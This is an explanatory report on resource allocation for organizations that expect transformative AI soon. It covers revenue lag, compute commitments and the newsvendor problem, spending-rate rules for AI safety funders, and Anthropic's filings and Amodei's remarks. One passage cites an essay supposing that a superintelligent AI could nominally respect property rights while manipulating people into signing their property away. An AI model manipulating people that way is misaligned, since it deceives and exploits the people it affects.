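# How an organization that expects transformative AI soon should allocate its resources, and what its spending reveals

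## What is being decided, and what "confident" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most skilled intellectual work and so changes the whole economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some heads of leading AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that several independent forecasting methods now give earlier dates than they used to. An organization that shares this expectation must still decide how much to spend this year and how much to keep, how much computing capacity to order, what to sell in the meantime, and what to do if it is wrong.

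Outsiders watch those decisions for signs of what the companies believe, and they disagree about how to read them. The computer scientist Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, argued that a company expecting its technology to run much of the economy would not chase advertising money with AI-made videos. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised $141 billion and held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and it is natural to ask why a company that expects a new economy within years would hold so much of today's money. The essay *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* collects inferences of this kind and rejects them, arguing that a company can expect AI far beyond human ability soon and still do all the things that critics find suspicious.

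Much of the disagreement comes from the word "confident". A company can be confident about when the technology will exist but quite unsure about when it will make money. A spending plan depends on both dates.

### How a frontier developer works

The organization has money, staff, time and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) to allocate. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) spends months training a model, sells access to it, and uses the income and its investors' money to pay for a larger successor. Its activities compete most directly for compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that splits all its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so a larger share for one leaves less for the other two.

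Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its share sale, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion, about four times as much, on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. A developer that spends this way can lose money even while every model it sells makes a profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in a February 2026 interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion, but in the same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model.

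A developer has to choose its computing capacity before it knows what customers will want. Amodei put the time needed to build or reserve a data centre at a year or two, so a developer chooses its 2028 capacity in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about another year. Developers usually secure capacity through a commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity whether or not they need it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts include $417 billion of capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 and a further $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031.

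The total has since grown to $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to an amended filing of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the coming year's obligations are about as large as the company's annualized revenue. Customers have not committed to matching spending, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn put the revenue under contract but not yet delivered at about $10.8 billion in June.

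Ordering too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

### When the technology exists, and when it pays

In this report, a timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. A believer is an organization that gives a high probability to arrival within a few years. A sceptic expects AI to be a valuable but ordinary technology over the same years. The capability date is when transformative AI first exists, even if only inside a laboratory.

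Amodei has given unusually plain numbers for when a "country of geniuses in a data center" will arrive, by which he means AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners that can do the digital work people do. He told Patel that he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He put the chance of arrival within ten years at 95% to 99%, having said 90% earlier in the same conversation. He has an interest in these numbers, since a near date helps Anthropic raise money, and he was also defending the size of its compute orders in that conversation. For a contract that starts in 2028, the 50/50 estimate matters more than the confident-sounding ten-year one, because it leaves half the probability on dates too late to help.

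The revenue lag is the time between the capability date and when the technology brings in the income it makes possible. Amodei thought it could be one or two years, or even five, though he doubted five. He reasoned that a large company must take a new tool through legal review, security checks and purchasing, and then someone must explain it to managers two levels down. Medicine is slower still, because even if AI designed a drug quickly, the drug would still need trials, manufacture and approval. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public.

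Patel doubted that the lag is separate from the AI's capability. He thought hiring AI should be easier than hiring people, which firms do all the time, because an AI worker can read a firm's whole message archive in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. If established companies refused to employ a country of geniuses, he argued, the geniuses could found their own companies or work on AI research. A long lag would then be a sign that the AI was less capable than its makers supposed.

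Anthropic's sales are only partial evidence on this question. They grew about tenfold a year up to the end of 2025. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 they rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, a pace that would multiply them by between four and five over a year. Adoption has therefore been very fast but well short of instant, much as Amodei describes. But he was clear in February that the country of geniuses did not yet exist, and sales of weaker systems cannot show how quickly it would be put to work. Patel's objection therefore still holds for the most capable systems, but it is weaker for less capable ones.

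To see how much the lag matters, suppose that the capability date falls in year 1, in year 2, in year 3 or after year 3, each with probability 0.25, and that the lag is one, two or five years, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The lag lengths are Amodei's, but the probabilities are only illustrative, and the example treats the lag as independent of the date. Each cell below gives the year the revenue arrives and the probability of that combination of date and lag.

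| Capability date | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Year 2: 0.10 | Year 3: 0.10 | Year 6: 0.05 |
| Year 2 | Year 3: 0.10 | Year 4: 0.10 | Year 7: 0.05 |
| Year 3 | Year 4: 0.10 | Year 5: 0.10 | Year 8: 0.05 |
| Later | Year 5 or after: 0.10 | Year 6 or after: 0.10 | Year 9 or after: 0.05 |

This organization is 75% sure that transformative AI will arrive within three years, but only 30% sure that the revenue will arrive in that time (the sum of the three cells where it does). The cumulative probability reaches 50% in year 2 for the technology and in year 4 for the revenue.

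If the organization were certain the technology would arrive within three years, with equal chances for each year, the probability of revenue in that time would rise only to 40%. Keeping the original 75% chance of arrival but fixing the lag at one year would raise it to 50%. Replacing the 75% with Amodei's even odds, also spread evenly over the three years and with the lag uncertain again, would lower it to 20%.

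A company can sincerely predict that transformative AI is near and still budget as if most of the revenue were further off. Patel suggested that Amodei's purchases would also suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of AI revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how the trillions could fail to arrive before 2030. In his slow case, the "country of geniuses" comes in 2028 and takes two more years to generate that revenue.

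### Who keeps the gains, and what money will buy

When AI raises income across the economy, its developers receive only part of the gain. If AI cures a disease, the patients gain most, and the drug company and the AI company divide what they can charge. Suppose AI is worth $2 trillion a year to its users and three equal developers supply it. If they keep a tenth of that value between them, each receives about $67 billion a year, close to what Anthropic owes over the next twelve months. If competition leaves them a fiftieth, each receives about $13 billion a year, even if the AI arrives at the same time.

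Amodei expects the share to be respectable. He foresees three or perhaps four firms, as in cloud computing, because building frontier models takes so much capital and skill, and he expects their products to differ more than cloud services do. He appealed to the Cournot model, in which each of a few firms chooses how much to produce given what the others produce. In its textbook form, with n identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, the price exceeds cost by 1/(n + 1) of the gap between cost and the most any customer would pay. That margin is half the gap for a monopolist, a quarter with three firms, and under a twentieth with twenty.

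Patel replied that a developer can charge only for being better than the next best alternative, and that ideas in AI research spread quickly, so the developer must constantly renew its lead. Amodei allowed that his own argument has an exception if AI models become able to build AI models, because the skill that keeps newcomers out could then spread through the whole economy. He placed that well after the country of geniuses. AI that does most skilled work would presumably do AI research too, so the more literally an organization takes its own forecast, the less it can count on scarce expertise to protect its margins. The cost of the chips would still keep many entrants out.

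It is unclear whether money will be worth more or less after the transformation. Amodei thinks the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year. If returns on savings followed growth, $1 billion saved for ten years at 15% would become about $4 billion, compared with $1.2 billion at 2%, and an organization whose aims can wait would have good reason to save. But abundance could make most things so cheap that extra money hardly matters, and in a catastrophe the savings would be worth nothing. An organization that wants to influence how the transition goes has a further reason to discount later money, because the transition will be over by then.

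Two believers with identical timelines can therefore disagree about whether holding $131 billion is sensible, and neither need be insincere.

### Expected value, options and hedges

The organization can turn such beliefs into a decision by calculating an action's expected value, which is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the organization in the example has $10 billion and a supplier offers it capacity for the whole sum. The capacity will earn $30 billion if the new revenue arrives within three years and nothing otherwise. The expected value is 0.30 × 30 − 10, a loss of $1 billion. A manager who mistakenly used the 75% figure, which is about when the capability arrives rather than the revenue, would get 0.75 × 30 − 10, a gain of $12.5 billion.

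Now suppose the capacity earns $50 billion in the good case. The expected value becomes 0.30 × 50 − 10, a gain of $5 billion, but the organization has a 0.70 probability of losing everything it has. Ruin is a loss large enough to end the organization, so that it can make no further choices. Expected value is a fair guide for someone who will make many such bets, because the wins pay for the losses, but a poor one for a bet that may be the last. Amodei himself says that an error of a single year in a large enough compute order would bankrupt a developer.

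Waiting can also be worth money, because it lets the organization decide with more information. This worth is called option value. In the $30 billion version, suppose the supplier charges $1 billion to hold the capacity for a year at the same price. The technology has a 0.25 probability of arriving in that year. If it does, the chance of revenue by year 3 is 0.8, and buying is worth 0.8 × 30 − 10, or $14 billion. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 0.13, buying would lose $6 billion on average, and the organization declines. The option is therefore worth 0.25 × 14, or $3.5 billion, which leaves $2.5 billion after the fee, whereas committing at once loses $1 billion on average. The calculation assumes that capacity bought a year later still comes into use in time, and with lead times of a year or two it often would not.

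A hedge is spending that pays off mainly if the organization's central belief proves wrong. Suppose the organization borrows enough to buy the capacity and also put $1 billion into an advertising business. The business will return $4 billion if the transformation is late and nothing if it is prompt, because the organization will by then have better uses for the staff and chips. The hedge reduces the organization's gain from $20 billion to $19 billion if the transformation is prompt, and its loss from $10 billion to $7 billion if it is late. The defenders' reply to Newport, in its simplest form, is that an organization that believes in the transformation might still sell adverts because it knows that it could be wrong.

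*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises decision-makers to prioritize spending that is useful whichever way things turn out. Its examples for governments are technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate and monitor AI systems.

### What the organization wants

What counts as a gain depends on an organization's aims, which this arithmetic does not specify. Organizations in this field pursue at least four aims, and the same belief leads to different actions under each.

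An organization that wants profit cares about when revenue arrives and its share of the gains. It turns down the $30 billion contract above because a 30% chance is too small. It may prefer to let rivals pay for the breakthrough and enter later, if it expects the knowledge to spread.

If the aim is to be first, the capability date matters most, so the 75% becomes the relevant number and the revenue lag is mainly a financing problem. Such an organization might sign the same contract, use the capacity for research, and accept an expected loss of $1 billion to improve its position in the race. It would still need customers because, as Amodei pointed out to Patel, a developer that put all its compute into training would have no revenue and so could not raise money or buy the next year's capacity.

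For an organization that wants a safe outcome, the scarce resource is time before the capability date. In the example, a safety project that takes three years has a one-in-four chance of finishing before the technology arrives. That is a reason to spend on safety research at once and to try to delay the date, whereas a company that wants to be first would have reason to hurry. Amodei has also argued for delay. He said in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers used it for alignment (the work of making AI systems act as intended).

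An organization that puts survival first considers the worst cases before the average. It refuses even the $50 billion contract, because no average return could justify a 70% chance of ruin. It keeps cash, builds dull businesses, and may pay extra for contracts it can cancel. To an outsider, its spending looks much like that of an organization that doubts transformative AI is coming soon.

Real organizations mix these aims, sometimes by law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a duty to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get. An organization can also pursue different aims at different times. In *Comments on Anthropic's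 Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a critic of the company, infers from its conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. If so, the company would buy compute as any racing company would until the pause, and those purchases would reveal little about how much it cares about safety. CA23 also counts commercial success in the strategy's favour because it brings influence over policy, so even the pursuit of revenue is consistent with more than one of the four aims.

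## How fast to spend when the date may be near

A charitable funder of AI safety research has a fixed fund, no product and no customers. Each year it decides how much to give away and how much to leave invested. This is the simplest version of the choice that AI developers face, because the right split depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives and how useful money is before and after that date.

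### A rule for the spending rate

Suppose the good done by a year's grants rises with the logarithm of the amount, so each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit. Let h be the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, if it has not arrived already. Let d be the ordinary discount rate, which covers everything else that could make later grants worth less, such as a war or the funder's own collapse. Let B be the weight, in years, that the funder puts on the money it still holds when the AI arrives. A fund that is 1% larger at arrival does as much good as grants that are 1% larger in each of B years beforehand.

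With logarithmic value, the best plan is to give away a constant share s of whatever remains. If investments return r a year, the fund grows at the rate r − s, or shrinks if s is the larger. The chance that AI has not yet arrived falls at the rate h, and discounting takes off a further d, so a benefit t years away gets the weight e^(−(d + h)t). Adding up the grants before arrival and the money left at arrival gives an expected value of

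log(s)/(d + h) + (1 + hB)(r − s)/(d + h)²

plus terms that do not depend on s. The first part rises with s, because each year's grants are a larger share of the fund. The second part falls, because the fund drains faster and leaves less for later grants and for the end. The two effects balance when

s = (d + h)/(1 + hB).

The table gives the yearly spending rate for d = 0.02. The right-hand column (h = 0.3) is for an organization that expects transformative AI soon. At that value, the chance of arrival within three years is 59%, a little above Amodei's even odds.

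| Weight on money after arrival | h = 0.03 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 5% | 32% |
| B = 5 | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| B = 50 | 2% | 2% |
| B = 100 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

If money is useless after arrival, the believer should spend more than six times as fast as the sceptic. At B = 50, the expected date doesn't affect how fast to spend. This is the case for a funder that could go on making equally useful grants forever, because it would value its fund at 1/d times the logarithm of the fund's size, and 1/0.02 is 50. Arrival changes nothing for this funder, so it spends at the discount rate, 2% a year. Above 50, a nearer date is a reason to spend more slowly. The value of money after arrival therefore matters as much as the date, and a funder that gives away 2% a year may hold almost any view about when AI will come.

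A funder that is unsure about B should use its average, because the expected value is linear in B. Suppose the funder sees a 90% chance that money will be useless and a 10% chance that it will be as useful as now. The average B is then 5, and the spending rate drops from 32% to about 13%. A funder should therefore spend at the fastest pace only if it is very sure that money will be worthless.

### What money will be worth afterwards

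Even without a catastrophe, money may be worthless if owners can't enforce their claims. *On owning galaxies*, an essay on property after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), argues that an advanced AI could nominally respect property rights and still get people to sign their property away in a legally binding form. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive indefinitely, because governments even now don't reliably respect them over long periods. He also expects money to matter less if things go well, since funding will be abundant by then and it will be too late for money to change the outcome.

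A commenter on *On owning galaxies* replied that the later system of government might grow out of the present one. The people running AI companies and governments are rich and have an interest in preserving the value of money, and an AI that does what they ask would help them do so.

Another argument for a high B concerns the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply. *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2026) discusses the idea that donors should wait to do most of their spending until then. They could buy AI labour instead of hiring people, which would remove the main obstacle to growing an organization quickly. Prices would shift as intellectual work became cheap, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find great bargains. Their investments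 might also have multiplied by 10 to 100 by then.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested giving away about 5% of a large donor's budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, on behalf of the funding platform Manifund, suggests 30% to 50%. Over the 3.4 years from her post to that date, ignoring investment growth, 5% comes to about 1.5% a year, 30% to about 10% and 50% to about 20%. With d and h as before, the rule gives those rates when B is about 67, 7 and 2, so the two sides need not disagree about the date. At this discount rate, MacAskill's figure requires a B above 50 whatever the date, which means that money would have to become more useful after arrival than it is now.

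Much of her argument is about a donor's share of total funding. Many future donors hold stock in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with the AI investments of a donor who waits. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's funding. Other donors, who have not yet begun to give, hold AI stocks that could pay for a further $100 billion a year. If the first donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the others' potential giving will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and the first donor will supply only about 1% of the total. She assumes that influence depends on a donor's share of all funding and that the other donors do give on that scale. But she identifies a real weakness in the case for waiting, because a high return helps much less when everyone else earns it too.

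Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, studies the same competition for shares across a whole economy. In the model, transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year and replaces all human labour, while the total amount of labour stays fixed. Each household receives AI labour in proportion to (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ, with wealth measured on the day AI arrives. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and higher values favour the rich more.

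Saving therefore earns its normal return plus a claim on the wages that AI will later take over. Maresca took the arrival dates from two forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. With λ = 0, the one-year interest rate is about 3% under both. With λ = 1, it is 9.9% under Cotra's dates and 16.3% under Metaculus's, which put more of the probability on the next few years. Raising λ to 4 adds only one or two points more. (Whether actual interest rates reveal what investors expect is a matter for the section on raising money.)

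When wealth has no effect on the allocation, households expect to be much richer, so they run down their capital and have negative saving rates for the first 5 to 12 years. When wealth does affect the allocation, they begin by saving about 80% of output. The same forecast leads to opposite behaviour depending on what wealth will buy afterwards, as it does for the charitable funder. This saving gives no household an advantage, because the households are identical and everyone's share stays the same.

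Maresca concedes that the saving rates are extreme, and the model leaves out catastrophe and any growth in the supply of AI labour. More importantly for B, the paper assumes λ. It works out what follows if wealth decides who controls AI, but offers no evidence that it will. Some people who take the possibility seriously want to prevent it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before AI determines permanent rights over the resources of space. If such objections prevail politically, B will be lower.

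### Diminishing returns and a fuller model

The spending rule does not depend on the investment return r. Higher returns leave more money for later, but each later dollar then adds less, and with a logarithm the two effects cancel exactly. This result depends heavily on the logarithm. If the good done by grants is instead proportional to the amount raised to the power a, and money is useless after arrival, the best rate becomes (d + h − ar)/(1 − a). With a = 0.3, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly than with a logarithm. The funder should then spend 44% a year if its investments return 5%, but only 13% if they grow tenfold in three years. The very high returns MacAskill hopes for can thus justify slower spending even for someone who expects money to become useless, provided that large budgets remain nearly as productive per dollar as small ones.

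Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used that same power of 0.3 for research in a much more detailed model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, corresponds to transformative AI here.) In the model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, which they estimate at $4 billion, and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, which decay over time. Influence decays much faster, with a half-life of under three years, and becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it. The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness. The probability of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes the probability of success averaged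 over the possible arrival dates, and places no value on leftover money.

Their average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund each year, were roughly as follows.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that actual spending at the time was 3% a year or less. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the probability of success by 39% (in relative terms) if the problem was of medium difficulty and the date was 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem was hard and the date was 2050.

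As of 2022, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 corresponds to an h of about 0.09, for which the simple rule gives 11% a year when B = 0. Cook and Corlouer's rates are two or three times that. One likely reason is that their curve is S-shaped, so a funder benefits from spending quickly if it can reach the steep part in time. They found that a funder with a tenth of the money should instead save until it has enough to reach the steep part. They also tried adding a "fire alarm", a warning some months before AGI that lets the funder spend part of its reserves at the last minute. This raised the recommended spending rates, though one might expect it to favour saving.

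The model is now mainly of historical interest. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admitted to spending little more than five minutes on some of them. It also leaves out research that others pay for, an omission the two authors considered its biggest weakness. They counted $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried in the wider community's wealth less than three weeks before his company FTX went bankrupt. A fund can lose its savings as well as run out of time, and a higher d accounts for that risk only crudely.

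An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, values money left when AI arrives by its logarithm, which makes it closer to the simple rule. It also implies faster spending when AI is nearer. The spending rule gives the same result for any B below 1/d, so the result depends on giving leftover money a modest weight. More recent contributions, including the exchange between MacAskill and Carol N, have mostly been arguments about B and how quickly money can turn into useful work.

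### Talent and learning take time

The rule allows a funder to move from spending 2% a year to 32% overnight, which no real funder could do well. Suppose it can at most double its rate each year without wasting money. It then needs four years to reach 32%, and with h = 0.3, transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving first. A funder that may want to spend quickly later has to start raising its rate now, even if it thinks its best opportunities are still to come.

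*We need unhobbled donors* attributes the delay to the time needed to train new staff and the years it takes policymakers and AI companies to trust a new institution. Donors can also cause delay by having too few grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from May 2026, the funder Coefficient Giving estimated that one new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

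A commenter found this puzzling and named five organizations that could each put another $10 million to good use. The reply was that such groups might be worth funding but less so than the alternatives, or might not have been assessed yet. The grantmakers also spent much of their time designing new organizations and looking for founders, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient Giving's own high standards therefore caused part of the shortage, and it could have spent faster by lowering them.

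*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* points out that donors will be wiser next year mainly because of what people try this year. Someone has to fund those attempts, which weakens the case for waiting to learn more. A single small donor can still wait and learn from projects that others fund, but a funder that supplies much of the field's money can't rely on others in this way.

MacAskill accepts part of this. According to Carol N, he thinks the best use of money now is often to help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. She answers that ordinary grants already do this, because they create organizations and give donors practice. MacAskill has also said his whole argument might fail if expanding philanthropy depends on real-world lessons learned one after another, which extra AI labour could not speed up.

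### Patient giving and mission hedging

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that "patient" donors may do far more good by investing for decades or centuries. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'*, a 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours, opens with the example of $1,000 growing at 5% a year into $17 million after 200 years. But with logarithmic value, r cancels, so compound growth alone does not justify waiting. The patient donor saves because d is low. With no prospect of transformative AI, the rule reduces to s = d, so someone who discounts the future by 0.2% a year should give away 0.2% a year. If h is 0.3 and money is useless after transformative AI arrives, the same donor should give away 30% a year.

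Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a Patient Philanthropy Fund that invests most of its money and makes small grants. Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that a donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people today and let them invest it. The recipients would be as rich in a century as if the donor had waited, and in the meantime they could choose whether to spend it. The objection works well for cash gifts, but a research group can't spend money on a project now and also keep it for a better one.

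A funder that does save must also choose what to invest in. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposed "mission hedging", investing in the firms whose activities the funder opposes. In the model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then a shock changes both their returns and the size of the problem. If money does more good when the problem is worse, the foundation gains from holding assets that rise in value as the problem worsens. A charity fighting lung cancer might buy tobacco shares, so it has more to spend if smoking increases.

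Suppose a funder can choose between an index fund that returns 10% and AI shares that gain 80% if AI advances quickly and lose 60% if it doesn't, with even odds. Both return 10% on average. If a dollar spent in the fast case does twice as much good as one spent in the slow case, a dollar invested in AI shares produces 0.5 × 2 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.0 units of good, compared with 1.65 from the index fund. But if a dollar does only half as much good in the fast case, because there is so little time to spend it, the AI shares produce 0.65 and the index fund 0.83. The hedge does more good than the index fund only if money is more useful when AI advances quickly, which again depends on B and on how long organizations take to grow.

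Roth Tran's basic model assumes that buying the shares doesn't make the problem worse, but Mowshowitz thinks that investing in AI, if it has any effect, speeds it up. Also, many AI safety donors already own AI shares, so they will have more to give if AI advances quickly and less if it stalls. An extra dollar may therefore do the most good if AI stalls, and a new donor might do better to hold something other than AI shares.

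### What large funders did in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has sped up its spending. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It now requires fewer approvals for each grant, and it agreed to one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Other organizations have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026.

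The head of Coefficient Giving's AI work gave two main reasons for the speed: transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and organizations need time to prepare for money from a possible wave of new donors. Only the first reason depends on short timelines, and the same post describes most of the work as worth doing even if AI takes longer. A separate team plans specifically for transformative AI to arrive within the next few years.

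Part of the increase may reflect richer donors. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* discusses a gift to a charity that works mainly on global health. Coefficient Giving also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, and warned that much of its expected funding depended on very volatile assets. Under the rule, a funder whose wealth triples should triple its grants even if its views on AI have not changed. The 2025 figures are better evidence of a change in views, because giving to AI safety more than doubled while Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by just over 50%.

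None of these figures is a spending rate, meaning the share of a fund spent each year. A billion dollars a year is 32% of a $3.1 billion fund but 2% of a $50 billion one, and the two rates imply very different views of what money will be worth after AI arrives.

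## How much computing capacity to order in advance

A developer signs most of its compute orders a year or two before it knows what customers will buy. This gives it less room to correct a mistake than a charitable funder, which can give more next year if it gives too little this year. A developer turns customers away if it orders too little and owes money for machines that earn nothing if it orders too much. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will want one.

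### The ordering rule

Suppose a dollar of capacity supports p dollars of revenue if customers want it. A developer that has already ordered q dollars of capacity is thinking of adding one more. The extra dollar brings in p if demand turns out to exceed q, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth spending as long as p × P(demand > q) is more than 1. The developer should stop at the point where

P(the order covers demand) = (p − 1)/p,

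which is the margin divided by the price.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which $100 billion of compute a year, split evenly between serving customers and training, supports $150 billion of revenue. That makes p = 1.5, so the rule gives one third. A developer with that margin should order cautiously enough that it expects to run short two times in three, so a shortage alone doesn't show that a company ordered badly.

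Wider margins justify larger orders. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini, or about $2.10 of revenue per dollar. At that ratio the order should cover demand 52% of the time. In the third quarter the ratio fell to about 1.7, which lowers the figure to 42%. (Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the whole first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). The $9.7 billion that Kahn gave for research computing alone probably includes other research costs.)

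The simple rule leaves out the value of spare capacity, which a developer can use for research. If each dollar of spare capacity produces research worth 40 cents, the formula becomes (p − 1)/(p − 0.4), and with p = 1.5 the order should cover demand 45% of the time instead of 33%. The rule also leaves out the option of fixing a shortage later. If spare capacity is worthless but the developer can rent emergency capacity for $1.30, ordering too little costs only 30 cents per dollar, and the figure drops from 33% to 0.3/1.3, or 23%. In a boom, however, there may be no emergency capacity to rent.

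### A worked example

All amounts are in billions of dollars a year. Revenue starts at 10. After two years it is 1,000 if it grows tenfold a year, 250 if fivefold, and 90 if threefold. With p = 1.5, serving that demand takes capacity of 667, 167 and 60, respectively. The developer must choose its order now, and its profit is its sales minus the cost of the order.

| Order | Profit if revenue could reach 1,000 | If 250 | If 90 | Expected profit, odds 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | Expected profit, odds 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
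|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 167 | 83 | 83 | −77 | 35 | 67 |
| 667 | 333 | −417 | −577 | −240 | 92 |

With the first set of odds, the middle order is slightly better than the small one, and the large order is far worse than either. With the second set, the large order has the best average. The large order becomes the best choice when the chance of tenfold growth passes two thirds, because each dollar ordered beyond 167 earns 50 cents if growth is tenfold and loses a dollar if it isn't. A company that is 60% sure of tenfold growth should still choose the middle order.

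In the earlier example, the 75% chance that the technology arrives within three years would justify the large order, but the 30% chance that the revenue arrives by then would not.

### Why a confident company may still refuse

For the company that assigns a 70% probability to tenfold growth, choosing the large order over the middle one costs another 500 and raises expected profit by 25, or five cents per extra dollar. It also brings a 30% chance of losing more than 400.

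Suppose the company has 130 in cash, roughly what Anthropic holds, and can't borrow more. In the worst case it loses the size of its order minus 90, so the largest order it is certain to survive is 220. That order has an expected profit of 70, which is 22 less than the large order's. If the company instead placed an order like the large one every two years, its chance of surviving three of them would be 0.7³, or 34%.

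This calculation changes for shareholders because bankruptcy law limits their losses to the value of their stake. If the company were worth nothing beyond its 130 in cash, the large order would be worth 0.7 × 333 − 0.3 × 130, or 194, to them, and they would want to place it. Suppliers and lenders would bear the rest of any loss. But in a bankruptcy shareholders would also lose the value of the company's future business, and once that value passes about 423, the middle order is better for them too. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and OpenAI was reportedly raising money in November at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). On these numbers, a start-up with little to lose has reason to place the large order, but both of the leading developers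 have too much at stake.

Using spare capacity for research may lower the probability of tenfold growth a company needs to justify the large order (from 67% to 55% in the 40-cent case). It doesn't remove the danger, because the company still has to pay its cloud provider and research results don't bring in the cash to do so.

### Amodei's trillion-dollar order

Amodei did nearly the same calculation in his February 2026 conversation with Patel. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year after three years of roughly tenfold growth, and two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute starting then, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if he did and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could stop Anthropic from going bankrupt. Fivefold annual growth,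 or tenfold growth that came a year late, would also bankrupt it. He had therefore bought enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

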